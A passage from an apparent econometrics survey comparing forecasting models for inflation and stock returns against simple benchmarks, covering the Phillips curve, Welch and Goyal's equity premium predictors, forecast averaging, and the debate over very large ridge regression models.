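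The same change explains the naive forecast's later success. The best forecast in this model is a weighted average of past inflation, with weights that decline geometrically. The latest quarter gets about 75% of the weight when the trend is volatile, as in the 1970s. With the steadier trend after 1984, it gets about 35%, and the last four quarters together get 82%. An equal average of the last four quarters therefore approximates the post-1984 weights reasonably well but the 1970s weights poorly.

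Both models had the same trouble with past inflation, so something else must explain why the Phillips curve lost to the autoregression. One reason is that unemployment and other activity measures varied less after the mid-1980s, so a coefficient of the same size explained less of the variation in inflation. In separate regressions for 1960–1983 and 1984–2004, an unemployment gap explained 10% and 4%, respectively, of the variation that past inflation left unexplained. The coefficient on the gap also shrank, from −0.37 to −0.10, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the true coefficient changed.

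A weaker signal can push the ratio up to 1, or slightly above it once estimation noise is included, but that alone does not explain a ratio of 1.48. The volatile training data may be part of the reason. The k/n penalty assumes a constant noise variance, but the coefficients used in 1984 came from 96 quarters in which the year-ahead noise variance was, by Stock and Watson's estimates, 5.7 times its later level. Four useless predictors would add 4/96, or 4.2%, of the old noise variance to the expected squared error, which is 24% of the new variance. This figure is rough because overlapping forecast errors raise the penalty and calmer predictors lower it. Even so, a relative loss can rise well above 1 when the link between unemployment and inflation stays the same.

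According to Stock and Watson's survey, Clark and McCracken found in 2006 that much of the Phillips curve's poor forecasting record could be due to chance even if the relationship were stable, although they also found signs that the coefficients on the output gap had changed. The years 1990 to 2003 contain only 14 non-overlapping year-ahead forecasts. Even if the errors were independent and normal, an average of 14 squared errors would have a standard error of 38% of its expected value.

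Economists have also proposed reasons why the relationship itself might have changed. The San Francisco Fed (2002) listed changes in monetary policy that affect people's expectations, changes in the age structure of the workforce, and changes in productivity.

### Stronger benchmarks and good episodes

The autoregression was a weak benchmark even in the 1970s. Stock and Watson also estimated a simple form of their trend-and-noise model with a rolling window of 40 quarters. Its year-ahead loss relative to the autoregression was 0.86 in the earlier period and 0.93 in the later one. Dividing the unemployment model's scores by these gives 1.02 and 1.59, so its 12% gain over the autoregression in the earlier period disappears. Two years ahead, the unemployment model still had a 31% lower loss in that period. The unemployment model doesn't nest this benchmark, so the tests for nested models don't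 apply to these ratios.

Stock and Watson's 2008 study compared 192 forecasting methods on five inflation measures, with data from 1953 to early 2008. The benchmark was a version of the trend model in which the size of the shocks changes over time. For consumer price inflation, an average of Phillips-curve forecasts had a root mean squared error 14% below the benchmark's in 1977–1982 and 4% below in 1985–1992, but higher than the benchmark's in later periods. Stock and Watson call this performance "episodic". When the unemployment model forecast well, models using other activity measures usually did too, and they conclude that the choice of activity measure matters less than whether to use one at all.

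*Has U.S. Inflation Really Become Harder to Forecast?* challenges the 2007 result using another benchmark, a noncausal autoregression, in which inflation depends on its future values as well as its past values. It finds little change in forecast accuracy between the periods.

Dotsey, Fujita and Stark (2017), in *Do Phillips Curves Conditionally Help to Forecast Inflation?*, used Giacomini and White's conditional test to look for periods when the Phillips curve improves inflation forecasts. Phillips-curve forecasts were worse on average than forecasts from past inflation alone. They did better mostly when the economy was weak, and even those gains were fragile. The test has low power, so it could have missed some periods when the Phillips curve helped.

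Stock and Watson (2010), in *Modeling Inflation After the Crisis*, tried to build the recession pattern into the model by relating the gap between inflation and its trend to a new measure, the unemployment recession gap. They found a stable response. Ashley and Verbrugge (2020), in *Variation in the Phillips Curve Relation across Three Phases*, let the relationship differ between phases of the business cycle, and report stable coefficients and accurate forecasts through the Great Recession of 2007–2009. But those forecasts are conditional, which normally means that they take as given the path of another variable, which a forecaster at the time would also have had to predict.

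### One contest from estimation to test

The Stata example is small enough to replicate. Its larger model is a vector autoregression, a set of equations that forecasts inflation and unemployment together, though only the inflation equation affects a one-quarter forecast of inflation. Over the 55 forecasts, the mean squared error was 0.921 for the autoregression and 0.904 for the vector autoregression.

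1. MSE-F is 55 × (0.921 − 0.904)/0.904, or 1.04 before rounding. The 5% cut-off is 1.45, so the test doesn't reject.
2. MSE-t is 0.33. The cut-off is 1.14, so this test doesn't reject either.
3. ENC-F is 1.38. The cut-off is 1.03, so this test rejects the hypothesis that unemployment adds nothing.

The program for ENC-F multiplies the absolute values of the two errors. This can only make ENC-F too small, so correcting it would not overturn the rejection. The critical values are for P/R = 0.2 and the actual ratio is 0.25, a minor difference. A larger concern is that the standard error of each average loss is about twice what independent normal errors would give, which suggests that a few quarters with very large errors dominate both averages.

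The comparison gives some evidence that unemployment carries information about inflation, but almost none that using it makes forecasts noticeably better. The same comparison can turn out differently in other periods. Hubrich and West ran a monthly version for consumer prices with rolling windows, forecasting the twelve-month inflation rate one month ahead. They made 168 forecasts for 1970–1983 using 120-month windows, and 252 forecasts for 1984–2004 using 288-month windows.

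| | 1970–1983 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, typical error (percentage points) | 0.307 | 0.187 |
| Model with unemployment, typical error | 0.299 | 0.191 |
| Relative loss (mean squared error) | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Clark–West statistic | 3.44 | 1.87 |

The model with unemployment went from a 5% gain over the benchmark to a 5% loss, even though its typical error fell by more than a third. The Clark–West statistic of 1.87 suggests that unemployment may still have had some predictive value after 1984, but too little to offset the error in estimating its coefficients.

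### Using the figures available at each date

Many comparisons use the latest revised figures for past periods. Stock and Watson's 2007 study, for example, used data published in May 2005 for forecasts going back to 1970. Agencies revise GDP and its price index for years after the first release, so a forecaster in 1975 had different numbers. In a real-time comparison, the researcher estimates each model and makes each forecast from the data vintage of the forecast date, which is the set of figures available on that date. The researcher also has to choose whether to score forecasts against the first published outcome or a later revision, and this choice can change which model wins.

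Predictors measured relative to a trend are especially sensitive to later data, which change the estimate of the past trend. Stock and Watson calculated the unemployment gap in two ways, once using only data up to each date and once using later data as well. In a regression for 1984–2004, the gap calculated with later data explained 12% of the variation that past inflation left unexplained and was significant at the 1% level, while the other explained 4% and had a p-value of 0.29. Their survey describes a similar result that Athanasios Orphanides and Simon van Norden found for the output gap. Phillips curves with revised gaps fit the data well, but those using the gaps available at the time beat an autoregression only before 1983.

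A simple case shows how much revisions can worsen a forecast. Suppose the true gap x changes next year's inflation by βx, which has variance q. The first estimate of the gap is x + w, where w is unrelated noise with the same variance as x. The table gives the squared error that each way of using the gap adds to the forecast, excluding estimation noise.

| Forecast | Added squared error |
|---|---|
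| Ignores the gap | q |
| Revised gap, with coefficient β | 0 |
| First estimate of the gap, with coefficient β | q |
| First estimate of the gap, with coefficient β/2 | q/2 |

A comparison on revised data credits the larger model with the full q. A forecaster who learned β from revised data and applied it to the first estimate would do no better than one who ignored the gap. Estimating the coefficient from past first estimates would instead give β/2, the best coefficient for such noisy data, and keep half of the gain.

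Revisions also affect the tests. West's result that estimating the coefficients doesn't affect the variance of the average loss difference in large samples requires forecast errors to be uncorrelated with the predictors. In the third row, the forecast error contains −βw and the predictor contains w, so they are correlated. An error in the estimated coefficient then changes the average loss in proportion to its size, not just to its square, and the usual standard error omits this effect. The standard cut-offs for nested models also require forecast errors and predictors to be uncorrelated. A bootstrap that produces only one version of each series misses the correlation, because its artificial data are never revised.

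### Many predictors and machine learning

Stock and Watson's survey found that adding predictors improved inflation forecasts modestly at best, and unreliably. One study they describe tried 28 nonlinear models of consumer price inflation, including neural networks, and found little or no improvement for 1980–2004. Another collected 19,819 relative errors from 46 studies and found that models summarizing many series with a few common factors usually beat small models. But the 46 studies used different benchmarks, so an average of their relative errors is hard to interpret.

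Chi and colleagues returned to the question with their 130 predictors, training on data starting in 1960, tuning on 1980–1999 and testing on 2000–2024. Their neural networks included linear versions, so they could check whether nonlinearity helped. The table shows how much each model reduced the test-period loss, relative to the historical distribution, when forecasting next month's change in unemployment. Both models have the same moderate complexity (0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1).

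| Percentile of the forecast distribution | Neural network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| 25th | −0.5% | 1.9% |
| 50th | 5.8% | 7.0% |
| 75th | 10.5% | 9.2% |
| 95th | 28.7% | 28.2% |

Nonlinearity made little difference, but shrinkage mattered a great deal. Without a penalty, the network's loss for the median was 50% above the benchmark's, and the linear model's was 13% above it. We would expect this from the theory of estimation noise, since these are nested comparisons with a very large k.

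The gains come mostly from the upper percentiles, which describe the risk of a large rise in unemployment. Such rises happen mainly in recessions, and the test period includes those of 2001, 2007–2009 and 2020. At the median, the network's gain is 1.2 times its standard error and the linear model's is 1.6 times, while at the 95th percentile both are about 2.2 times. The predictors therefore seem to help most in warning of recessions, and the evidence for a gain in ordinary months is weak.

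The historical distribution was also an easier benchmark to beat than an autoregression would have been, because it ignores the tendency of unemployment to keep rising once it starts. An autoregression can use that pattern, so the gains over it would probably be smaller.

Chi and colleagues didn't forecast inflation, so their results can't show whether large models also beat simple ones during the high inflation of 2021–2023. Any study that scores those years has the same pooling problem as studies that include the 1970s. Suppose three years with errors as large as those of 1970–1983 were added to Stock and Watson's 84 quarters from 1984–2004. If the Phillips curve had a relative loss of 0.88 in the new years and 1.48 in the others, its overall score would be 1.14, because the three added years would account for 57% of the benchmark's total loss. A model could look much better simply because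 the scored period was more turbulent, so researchers should report the high-inflation years separately.

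## Contests over stock returns: the historical mean, and a second look with later data

Forecasters of stock returns mostly use one benchmark, the average past return, whereas forecasters of inflation have to choose among several. Welch and Goyal used the average to test the best-known predictors of the equity premium, which is the return on the S&P 500 index minus the short-term interest rate. From 1872 to 2005 the premium averaged 4.85% a year, with a standard deviation of 17.79%. After 20 years of data the average still has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the benchmark is itself noisy, and a larger model also has to estimate a slope.

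### One predictor at a time

Welch and Goyal add one lagged predictor to a constant in each basic model and re-estimate the model every year on all the data so far. Their main annual comparison starts forecasting 20 years after a predictor's data begin, and another starts in 1965. The table gives R-squared values in percent, adjusted for the number of coefficients. The "useless predictor" column gives the score that a predictor with no value would get on average in the 20-year comparison, using the formula k·ln(T/R)/P and the same adjustment. The last row uses the exact small-sample formula instead, because that model adds many predictors and its first training sample is short.

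| Predictor | Data begin | In-sample | Forecasts after 20 years | Useless predictor | Forecasts from 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend–price ratio | 1872 | 0.5 | −2.1 | −2.6 | −3.7 |
| Earnings–price ratio | 1872 | 1.1 | −1.8 | −2.6 | −1.1 |
| Book-to-market ratio | 1921 | 3.2 | −1.7 | −3.8 | −12.7 |
| Treasury-bill rate | 1920 | 0.3 | −3.4 | −3.8 | −4.9 |
| Term spread (long minus short interest rates) | 1920 | 0.2 | −2.4 | −3.8 | −3.0 |
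| Long-term bond return | 1926 | 1.0 | −11.8 | −4.1 | −18.4 |
| Net equity issues, relative to market value | 1927 | 8.2 | −5.1 | −4.1 | −6.8 |
| Share of equity in new issues | 1927 | 9.2 | 2.0 | −4.1 | −1.0 |
| All predictors at once | 1927 | 13.8 | −139 | −104 | −176 |

Most of the scores in the 20-year comparison are negative, but several are close to or slightly better than what a useless predictor would get. A score of −2% for the dividend–price ratio therefore means that a forecaster would have done about as well, or slightly better, with the historical average, but not that the ratio misleads forecasters.

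Estimation noise is a weaker explanation for the scores from 1965, because by then each regression had at least 38 years of data. The coefficient penalty is larger over 41 forecasts than over 114, but even with it a useless predictor would be expected to score between −3.5% and −4.4%. The book-to-market ratio scored −12.7% and the bond return −18.4%. Scores that low are more likely to come from an unstable relationship than from noise of the usual size, as Welch and Goyal argue. They also report that no annual model did well over the 30 years after the oil shock of 1973–1975.

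### Why the regression with everything does worst

Welch and Goyal call the regression with all the predictors the "kitchen sink". It had the best in-sample fit in the table and by far the worst forecasts. Fifteen of their variables have data back to 1927, but two are exact differences between others (the term spread, for example, is the long rate minus the short rate). That leaves 14 coefficients, including the constant, to estimate from about 20 annual observations at the first forecast.

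With n = 20 and k = 13, the exact formula (n − 2)/(n − k − 2) gives an expected squared error 3.6 times the benchmark's, even if the benchmark is right. Averaged over all 59 forecasts, the formula gives a relative loss of about 1.6. The actual relative loss was about 1.9, judging by Welch and Goyal's figures for root mean squared error, so estimation noise could account for roughly two thirds of the excess over 1. A relative loss of 1.9 corresponds to an out-of-sample R² of about −90%, and the coefficient penalty lowers it to −139%. That penalty makes sense for in-sample fit, but out-of-sample errors already include the error from estimating the coefficients, so the penalty counts it twice.

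Starting in 1965 should have helped, because noise alone would then give a relative loss of about 1.3, but the actual figure stayed near 1.9. These calculations assume that predictors vary independently from year to year. Valuation ratios and interest rates move slowly, which makes the noise worse, so the gap between 1.3 and 1.9 doesn't measure instability precisely.

Letting the data choose the predictors didn't solve the problem. Each year Welch and Goyal picked the combination of variables with the smallest total forecast error up to that date and used it for the next forecast. This procedure scored −22.5%.

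### Negative but significant

Some of Welch and Goyal's negative scores are statistically significant evidence in favor of the predictor. They explain in a footnote that they are testing whether the true slope is zero, not which forecast was more accurate.

For example, with annual forecasts from 1902, the ratio of three-year average earnings to prices had an adjusted score of −1.05%, significant at the 10% level. A useless predictor would be expected to score about −2.8% over the same dates. Before the coefficient penalty, the model and the historical average were almost exactly tied.

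This is still weak evidence for the ratio. The result comes from one of 90 combinations of ratio, horizon and start date that Welch and Goyal tried, and when forecasts began in 1965, the ratio's score fell to −3.4% and was no longer significant. An investor who had to pick one forecast would have gained nothing from using the ratio in either case.

### Ruling out implausible forecasts

Campbell and Thompson replied that no sensible investor would use these regressions mechanically. In the early 1930s, for example, earnings were very high relative to prices, which theory treats as a sign of high future returns. But the estimated slope was negative, so the regression predicted that stocks would do worse than bills. Campbell and Thompson therefore used the historical average as the forecast when the slope had the wrong sign, and set the forecast premium to zero when it was negative.

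They also used data from before 1927 only for estimation, which gave their older series up to 55 years of training data before the first forecast, and they didn't penalize the score for extra coefficients. Under these conditions the dividend–price ratio had an annual R-squared of 5.53% without any restrictions, compared with −2.1% in Welch and Goyal's main comparison. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of dates.

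The rules raised the number of predictors with positive scores from 5 to 8 of 12 in monthly data and from 5 to 7 in annual data. The table shows monthly R-squared values in percent.

| Predictor | No restriction | Slope rule | Forecast rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend–price ratio | −0.65 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Smoothed earnings–price ratio | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Book-to-market ratio | −0.43 | −0.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
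| Long-term interest rate | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Consumption–wealth ratio | −1.36 | −1.36 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Default spread | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.19 |

The rules improved the dividend–price regression's score by 0.73 points, much more than they would have by removing only ordinary estimation noise. The regression had 659 months of data before its first forecast, so the formula puts the average penalty for one useless slope at 0.09%, about an eighth of the improvement. The rules mattered mostly in a few episodes, when the slope was negative in the 1930s and when very high stock prices produced extremely low forecasts in the 1960s and 1990s.

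Campbell and Thompson went further and removed the estimated coefficients. In a simple model with constant growth, the expected return on stocks equals the dividend yield plus the growth rate of dividends. They used a valuation ratio, with or without a growth adjustment, directly as the forecast, with a slope of one and no constant. All 11 versions had positive monthly scores, from 0.24% to 0.97%, compared with −0.66% to 0.32% for the unrestricted regressions. The forecast no longer nests the historical average, and it has less estimation noise than the average, which still has to be estimated from volatile returns.

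Campbell and Thompson attribute the improvement to lower variance, noting that even false restrictions help if they reduce variance more than they add bias. The bias is visible in annual data, where fixing the coefficients on the assumption that dividends never grow in real terms cut the dividend–price ratio's score from 5.53% to 2.20%.

Their results by period suggest that variance isn't the whole explanation. For the smoothed earnings–price ratio, fixing the coefficients improved the monthly score by 0.77 points in 1927–1956 and by 1.07 points in 1980–2005. By 1980 the regression had nearly 1,200 months of data, so estimating one slope should have added only about 0.08% to the loss. The added loss is larger when the predictor is far from its average, as it was in the 1990s, but even at two standard deviations it would be about 0.34%. Fixing the coefficients probably also protected the forecast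 from a change in the relationship between the ratio and returns. Even then, its score for 1980–2005 was only 0.01%, so it roughly tied with the historical average.

Welch and Goyal accepted the forecast rule as reasonable but pointed out that it applies often. With the lagged version of the dividend yield, it replaced the regression's forecast with zero in 54% of months. Of the 11 monthly models that were significant in sample, seven still had negative adjusted scores after the restrictions. Welch and Goyal also found that one of the better models, based on consumption, wealth and income, depended on data that weren't yet available. With both rules, it gave an investor a gain equivalent to 0.06% a month if the data were available immediately and a loss of 0.12% with a one-month delay.

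### Averaging the forecasts

Rapach, Strauss and Zhou (2010), in *Out-of-Sample Equity Premium Prediction*, averaged the forecasts from many one-predictor regressions instead of choosing one predictor. They argued that no single model is reliable because forecasters don't know which predictors matter and the relationships keep changing. The averages beat the historical mean by a statistically and economically significant margin, partly, they argued, because averaging made the forecasts much less volatile.

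A simple calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose 13 uncorrelated predictors are equally useful, and together they would explain variation equal to 5% of the noise variance if the forecaster knew the coefficients. With 100 observations, the expected squared error above the noise variance is as follows.

| Forecast | Signal missed | Estimation noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 5.0% | 0% | 5.0% |
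| One predictor | 4.6% | 1.0% | 5.6% |
| All 13 in one regression | 0% | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| Average of the 13 one-predictor forecasts | 4.3% | 0.1% | 4.3% |

Every one-predictor model and the full regression forecast worse than the historical average, but the average of the 13 one-predictor forecasts does better. Averaging gives each predictor a thirteenth of its estimated slope. If the predictors are uncorrelated, this keeps about 15% of the available signal and less than 1% of the full regression's noise. If they are correlated, the average keeps more of the signal they share but cancels less of the noise. On this account, forecast averaging is a strong form of shrinkage towards the benchmark, so its success doesn't show that any one predictor is reliable.

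Estimating the weights can undo the gain from combining forecasts. Welch and Goyal combined each regression forecast with the historical average. For the share of equity in new issues, the weight on the regression that worked best in hindsight was 0.67, and it cut the root mean squared error by 0.39 percentage points. When they re-estimated the weight each year from past forecasts, the error rose by 0.06 points.

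Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* that the mean squared error of an equally weighted average of two forecasts equals the mean of their mean squared errors minus a quarter of the average squared gap between them. If both forecasts have a relative loss of 1.02 and the squared gap averages 0.08 times the benchmark's loss, the average forecast has a relative loss of 1.00. The average forecast's loss therefore never exceeds the average loss of the forecasts in the pool, but it can still exceed that of the historical mean.

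Averaging forecasts is a reasonable defense against estimation noise, but the evidence that it beats the historical mean depends on the period. In Feng and colleagues' tests with 13 predictors for 1996 to 2019, the equal-weighted average and an average with estimated weights both had negative R-squareds one month ahead. A mixture of the two scored as high as 5.41%. That is hard to believe, because it is more than four times the squared monthly Sharpe ratio that Campbell and Thompson used as a yardstick. The gains shrank when Feng and colleagues extended the data to December 2024. With data from 1973 to 2012, Thomadakis also found that averages did not consistently beat the historical mean, while the term spread did.

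### Twenty-nine newer predictors

Researchers kept proposing new predictors after Welch and Goyal's study. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested 29 of them, from 26 papers, along with the original 17, on data through 2021. More than a third of the new variables were no longer significant even in sample, and half of the others forecast poorly out of sample. A small number still did reasonably well both in and out of sample. Goyal and colleagues had reached a harsher conclusion in a 2021 working paper, where they reported that most variables had lost their in-sample support.

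*A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, by Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, has a table of results for each variable, using data to 2020. Selected rows are shown below. The R-squared values (in percent) aren't comparable between rows because the forecast horizons range from a month to a year.

| Predictor | In-sample t-statistic | Slope, first half of sample | Slope, second half | Out-of-sample R-squared |
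|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption–wealth ratio | 0.51 | 2.64 | −0.54 | −11.57 |
| Share of equity in new issues | −2.67 | −8.10 | −0.15 | −0.32 |
| Factor from many stocks' valuation ratios | 3.44 | 1.08 | 0.48 | −2.21 |
| Investment–capital ratio | −3.42 | −2.17 | −0.93 | 2.26 |
| Growth in consumer spending | −3.40 | −6.02 | −4.48 | 4.86 |
| Accruals (company earnings not yet received in cash) | 2.73 | 2.69 | 8.54 | 12.49 |

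The share of equity in new issues was the only predictor with a significant gain in annual data in the first study. With data to 2020, its slope was close to zero in the second half of the sample, and a second annual version of the test gave an R-squared of −15.68%. The investment–capital ratio, which had scored slightly below zero in annual data to 2005, had a positive score in the later quarterly data. Of the 14 original predictors that Welch and colleagues tested on monthly data, three had positive scores, and the highest was 0.14%.

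The score for accruals, an R-squared of 12.49%, looks almost too good. Campbell and Thompson put the squared annual Sharpe ratio of stocks at 11.8%, so by their formula an R-squared that high would more than double an investor's average excess return. The slope has the same sign in both halves, which is encouraging, but annual data give few forecasts.

### What later data can settle

A pseudo out-of-sample comparison estimates the regression without the later data, but the researcher has seen those data and usually chose the predictor because it had worked on them. Welch and Goyal acknowledge that this keeps their own scores from being truly out of sample.

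Cooper and Gulen (2006), in *Is Time-Series-Based Predictability Evident in Real Time?*, measured how much such a choice can matter. They replaced real predictors with random variables and searched over combinations of predictors and window lengths for the best out-of-sample result. After one search, the best random model showed 40% to 96% as much predictability as the best model with real data, depending on the data and the test. After 15 to 20 searches, the range was 65% to more than 100%. When they instead had a rule pick the predictors and the window at each date from past data alone, they found no predictability in two of their three datasets, and a little in the third only if trading was free.

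Data that arrive after publication can't have influenced the choice of predictor. Suppose many researchers test useless predictors and publish only those with a t-statistic above 1.96. The published t-statistics will average about 2.3, while the same predictors' t-statistics on new data will average zero. New data also provide a fair test of every other choice made before publication, including the split point and any sign restrictions.

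Goyal and colleagues' samples, however, combine old and new data. According to CXO Advisory's *Extended Sample Tests of Established Equity Premium Predictors* (2021), the original papers' data ended between 2000 and 2017, so the samples to 2021 add 4 to 21 years. The table illustrates how much the added years can show when a paper reported a t-statistic of 2.5 from 40 years of data. The middle column assumes that the result was pure luck. The last column assumes that the predictor is real and just strong enough to give a t-statistic of 2.5 on average in 40-year samples.

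| New years of data | Useless predictor still significant in the combined sample | Real predictor significant in the new data alone |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | 20% |
| 10 | 73% | 35% |
| 21 | 54% | 57% |

Both columns use a 5% test, two-sided for the combined sample and one-sided for the new data. The useless predictor usually stays significant in the combined sample because most of the data are still the old years, in which it did well by luck. A predictor that has lost significance therefore either had weak support to begin with or did badly in the new years, and one that is still significant may be so only because of the old data. Scoring only the years after each original sample would be a cleaner test, but with so few years it would miss most real predictors. Campbell and Thompson found in the 2005 working-paper version of their study that even a variable with a real and stable effect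 is quite likely to forecast poorly for a long time.

Later data also can't show why a predictor failed. The original result may have been luck, investors may have read the paper and traded the effect away, or the economy may have changed. The failures aren't independent, because all 46 variables were tested over the same crashes and recoveries. The few survivors are again the best of a large group, and if all 46 were useless, about two would pass a 5% test by chance. The survivors therefore need to be tested on new data. For a predictor as strong as the one in the table, a test would need about 40 more years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

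## Very short training windows and very large models: the dispute over 12 months and 12,000 predictors

Welch and Goyal's regression on all their predictors had too few observations for the number of coefficients it estimated, and it forecast far worse than the historical average. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, argue that the solution is to add far more predictors. They claim that models with more parameters than observations forecast US stock returns better than small models do, and that small models severely understate how predictable returns are. Their most extreme test fits a model with 12,000 predictors to 12 months of data.

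### Twelve thousand features from fifteen predictors

*The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly, 2025) uses monthly US stock-market returns from 1926 to 2020 and 15 original predictors, namely 14 of Welch and Goyal's variables and the previous month's return. The thousands of other predictors are random Fourier features made from these 15.

1. Draw 15 random numbers from a normal distribution, one for each predictor.
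2. Multiply each predictor by its number and add up the results.
3. Take the sine and the cosine of a multiple of that sum. These are two new features.
4. Repeat with new random numbers, 6,000 times in all.

Each feature is a different wavy function of the same 15 predictors, so the features add no new data. A weighted sum of enough of them can approximate almost any smooth relationship between the predictors and returns.

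With 12 months and 12,000 features, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data exactly. Ridge regression gives a single set by minimizing the average squared error plus a penalty z times the sum of the squared coefficients. A larger z pulls the coefficients toward zero. As z approaches zero, the "ridgeless" case, the solution approaches the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

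Kelly and colleagues re-estimated the model every month on a rolling window of R = 12 months, with penalties from 0.001 to 1,000, and had an investor hold stocks in proportion to the forecast. The annualized Sharpe ratio rose with the number of features and reached about 0.4. The strategy's abnormal return, the part that holding the market doesn't explain, had a t-statistic of 2.9.

The Sharpe ratio and the relative loss can disagree, because multiplying every forecast by three leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged but changes the squared errors. Suppose returns have a variance of 1 and a predictable part with a variance of 0.01. A forecast three times as large as the predictable part has a mean squared error of 0.99 + 4 × 0.01 = 1.03, compared with 1 for always forecasting zero. An investor who used it would have the same Sharpe ratio as with the correctly scaled forecast. A negative out-of-sample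 R-squared therefore doesn't refute a claim about the Sharpe ratio.

### Why this is still a nested comparison

Ridge regression normally leaves the intercept out of the penalty. The forecast is then the average return in the training window, plus each slope times the gap between that feature's current value and its window average. If all the slopes are zero, the forecast is just the average return. The 12-month average is therefore the nested benchmark, with k = 12,000, and raising the penalty z moves the large model towards it.

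*(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures the size of such a model by its effective degrees of freedom. This is 1 for the intercept plus d/(d + z) for each independent direction in which the features vary, where d is the variance in that direction and z is the penalty. A direction counts as almost a full coefficient if d is much larger than z and as almost nothing if d is much smaller. A model with 1,000 predictors and a penalty of a billion has about one effective degree of freedom, while an unpenalized model with 15 predictors has 16.

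Twelve months of data can vary around their average in at most 11 directions, so the 12,000-feature model has at most 12 effective coefficients, including the intercept. If each feature has a variance of 1 within the window, as in Guo and colleagues' setup, the variance averages roughly 1,000 per direction. A penalty of 1,000 then leaves fewer than seven effective coefficients.

### The error peak at k = R

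The theory is simplest if the predictors are uncorrelated and all useless. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (Coqueret and Laguerre, 2025) gives large-sample formulas for the ridgeless case that cover this setting. With c = k/R, the extra squared error, as a multiple of the noise variance, is c/(1 − c) when c is below 1 and 1/(c − 1) when c is above 1.

| Predictors per observation (k/R) | Extra squared error |
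|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |

The forecast error rises as k approaches R, as it does in ordinary regressions with small samples. At k = R, only one set of coefficients fits the training returns exactly, and those coefficients may be enormous. With more predictors, many sets fit, and the smallest of them gets smaller as k grows. The true coefficients are zero here, so smaller estimates are better, and the error falls back towards the benchmark's.

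This pattern, which statisticians call double descent, appears even though no predictor works. A falling error curve is therefore not evidence that large models can predict returns. Guo and colleagues plot the curve for real returns with windows of 12, 60 and 120 months. The ridgeless model's error peaks where the number of features equals the number of months and then declines. A model with a penalty of a billion, whose forecast is practically the window average, has a lower error at every model size. Guo and colleagues also prove that the best penalty is infinite if the true slopes are zero.

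If the predictors do have predictive power, the same formulas imply that the ridgeless model misses a share 1 − R/k of the signal, or 99.9% with 1,000 predictors per observation. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because real features are strongly correlated, all being built from the same 15 original predictors.

### The large model against a 12-month average

Guo and colleagues include an intercept, average the results over 100 draws of the random numbers, and compare the large model with the average return in the same 12 months. The table shows the ridgeless model with 12,000 features.

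| | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 | 1931–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio, holding the market | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Sharpe ratio, 12-month average | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Sharpe ratio, 12,000 features | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Out-of-sample R-squared against the 12-month average | −2% | −1% | −1% |
| Correlation between the two strategies' returns | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

Both strategies had a higher Sharpe ratio than the market in 1931–1974 and a lower one in 1975–2020. The large model's abnormal return has a t-statistic of 3.18 over the full sample, but this falls to 1.46 after controlling for the strategy that uses the average.

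Guo and colleagues also choose the penalty in real time. They select the largest one, a billion, in 48% of months and take this as support for zero slopes. This is weak evidence, because they choose each penalty by the forecast error in a single validation month. Returns are so noisy that the validation month's return is about equally likely to fall on either side of the window average. The largest penalty would therefore be chosen about half the time even if the predictors had some value.

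### The missing intercept

Kelly and colleagues leave out the intercept and don't center the features, so their model forecasts zero when all its coefficients are zero. Their nested benchmark is therefore a forecast of zero rather than the window average.

The choice of benchmark matters for a 12-month window. If returns are independent over time, a 12-month average adds a twelfth of the noise variance, or 8.3%, to the expected squared error. Guo and colleagues report an average return of 0.16 after scaling by volatility, so a forecast of zero adds only about 0.16², or 2.6%. By this calculation, an average should need about 40 months of data to beat zero. A model that roughly ties with the 12-month average on squared error could therefore lose to a forecast of zero. Capponi and colleagues compute their R-squared against zero because historical averages of stock returns are so noisy.

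Kelly and Malamud defend omitting the intercept partly by arguing that the average monthly return is close to zero, at 0.7%. Guo and colleagues answer that the regressions use the scaled return, whose average is far from zero, with a t-statistic of 5. *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), a seminar presentation at Seoul National University, reports another reason, that an intercept would lead the model to follow momentum, the tendency of recent returns to continue. Guo and colleagues' results support this, as the ridgeless strategy's correlation with the 12-month average is 0.86 with an intercept and 0.38 without one.

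A model without an intercept can still pick up the average return. Interest rates and valuation ratios barely move in 12 months, so an uncentered feature built from them is nearly constant and can stand in for an intercept. When Guo and colleagues center the features and still omit the intercept, the ridgeless model's Sharpe ratio falls from 0.40 to 0.18. With a penalty of 1,000, it falls from 0.46 to 0.12. These low ratios reflect the slopes alone, because the centered forecast is exactly the part that the slopes contribute in a model with an intercept.

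### Longer windows and shuffled predictors

The evidence is less one-sided with longer windows. The table gives full-sample results for the ridgeless model, with t-statistics for its abnormal return after controlling for the market and the window average.

| Window | Correlation with the window-average strategy, intercept included | t-statistic, intercept included | t-statistic, Kelly and colleagues' version |
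|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.86 | 1.46 | 1.88 |
| 60 months | 0.72 | 1.94 | 2.64 |
| 120 months | 0.66 | 2.25 | 2.63 |

Guo and colleagues discount the 120-month result partly because it isn't significant in either half of the sample. This objection is weak because the t-statistics in the two halves, 1.52 and 1.47, are about what a steady effect would produce. Their stronger objection is that an investor would have had to know in advance to use a low penalty. With a penalty chosen in real time, the t-statistic is 1.89.

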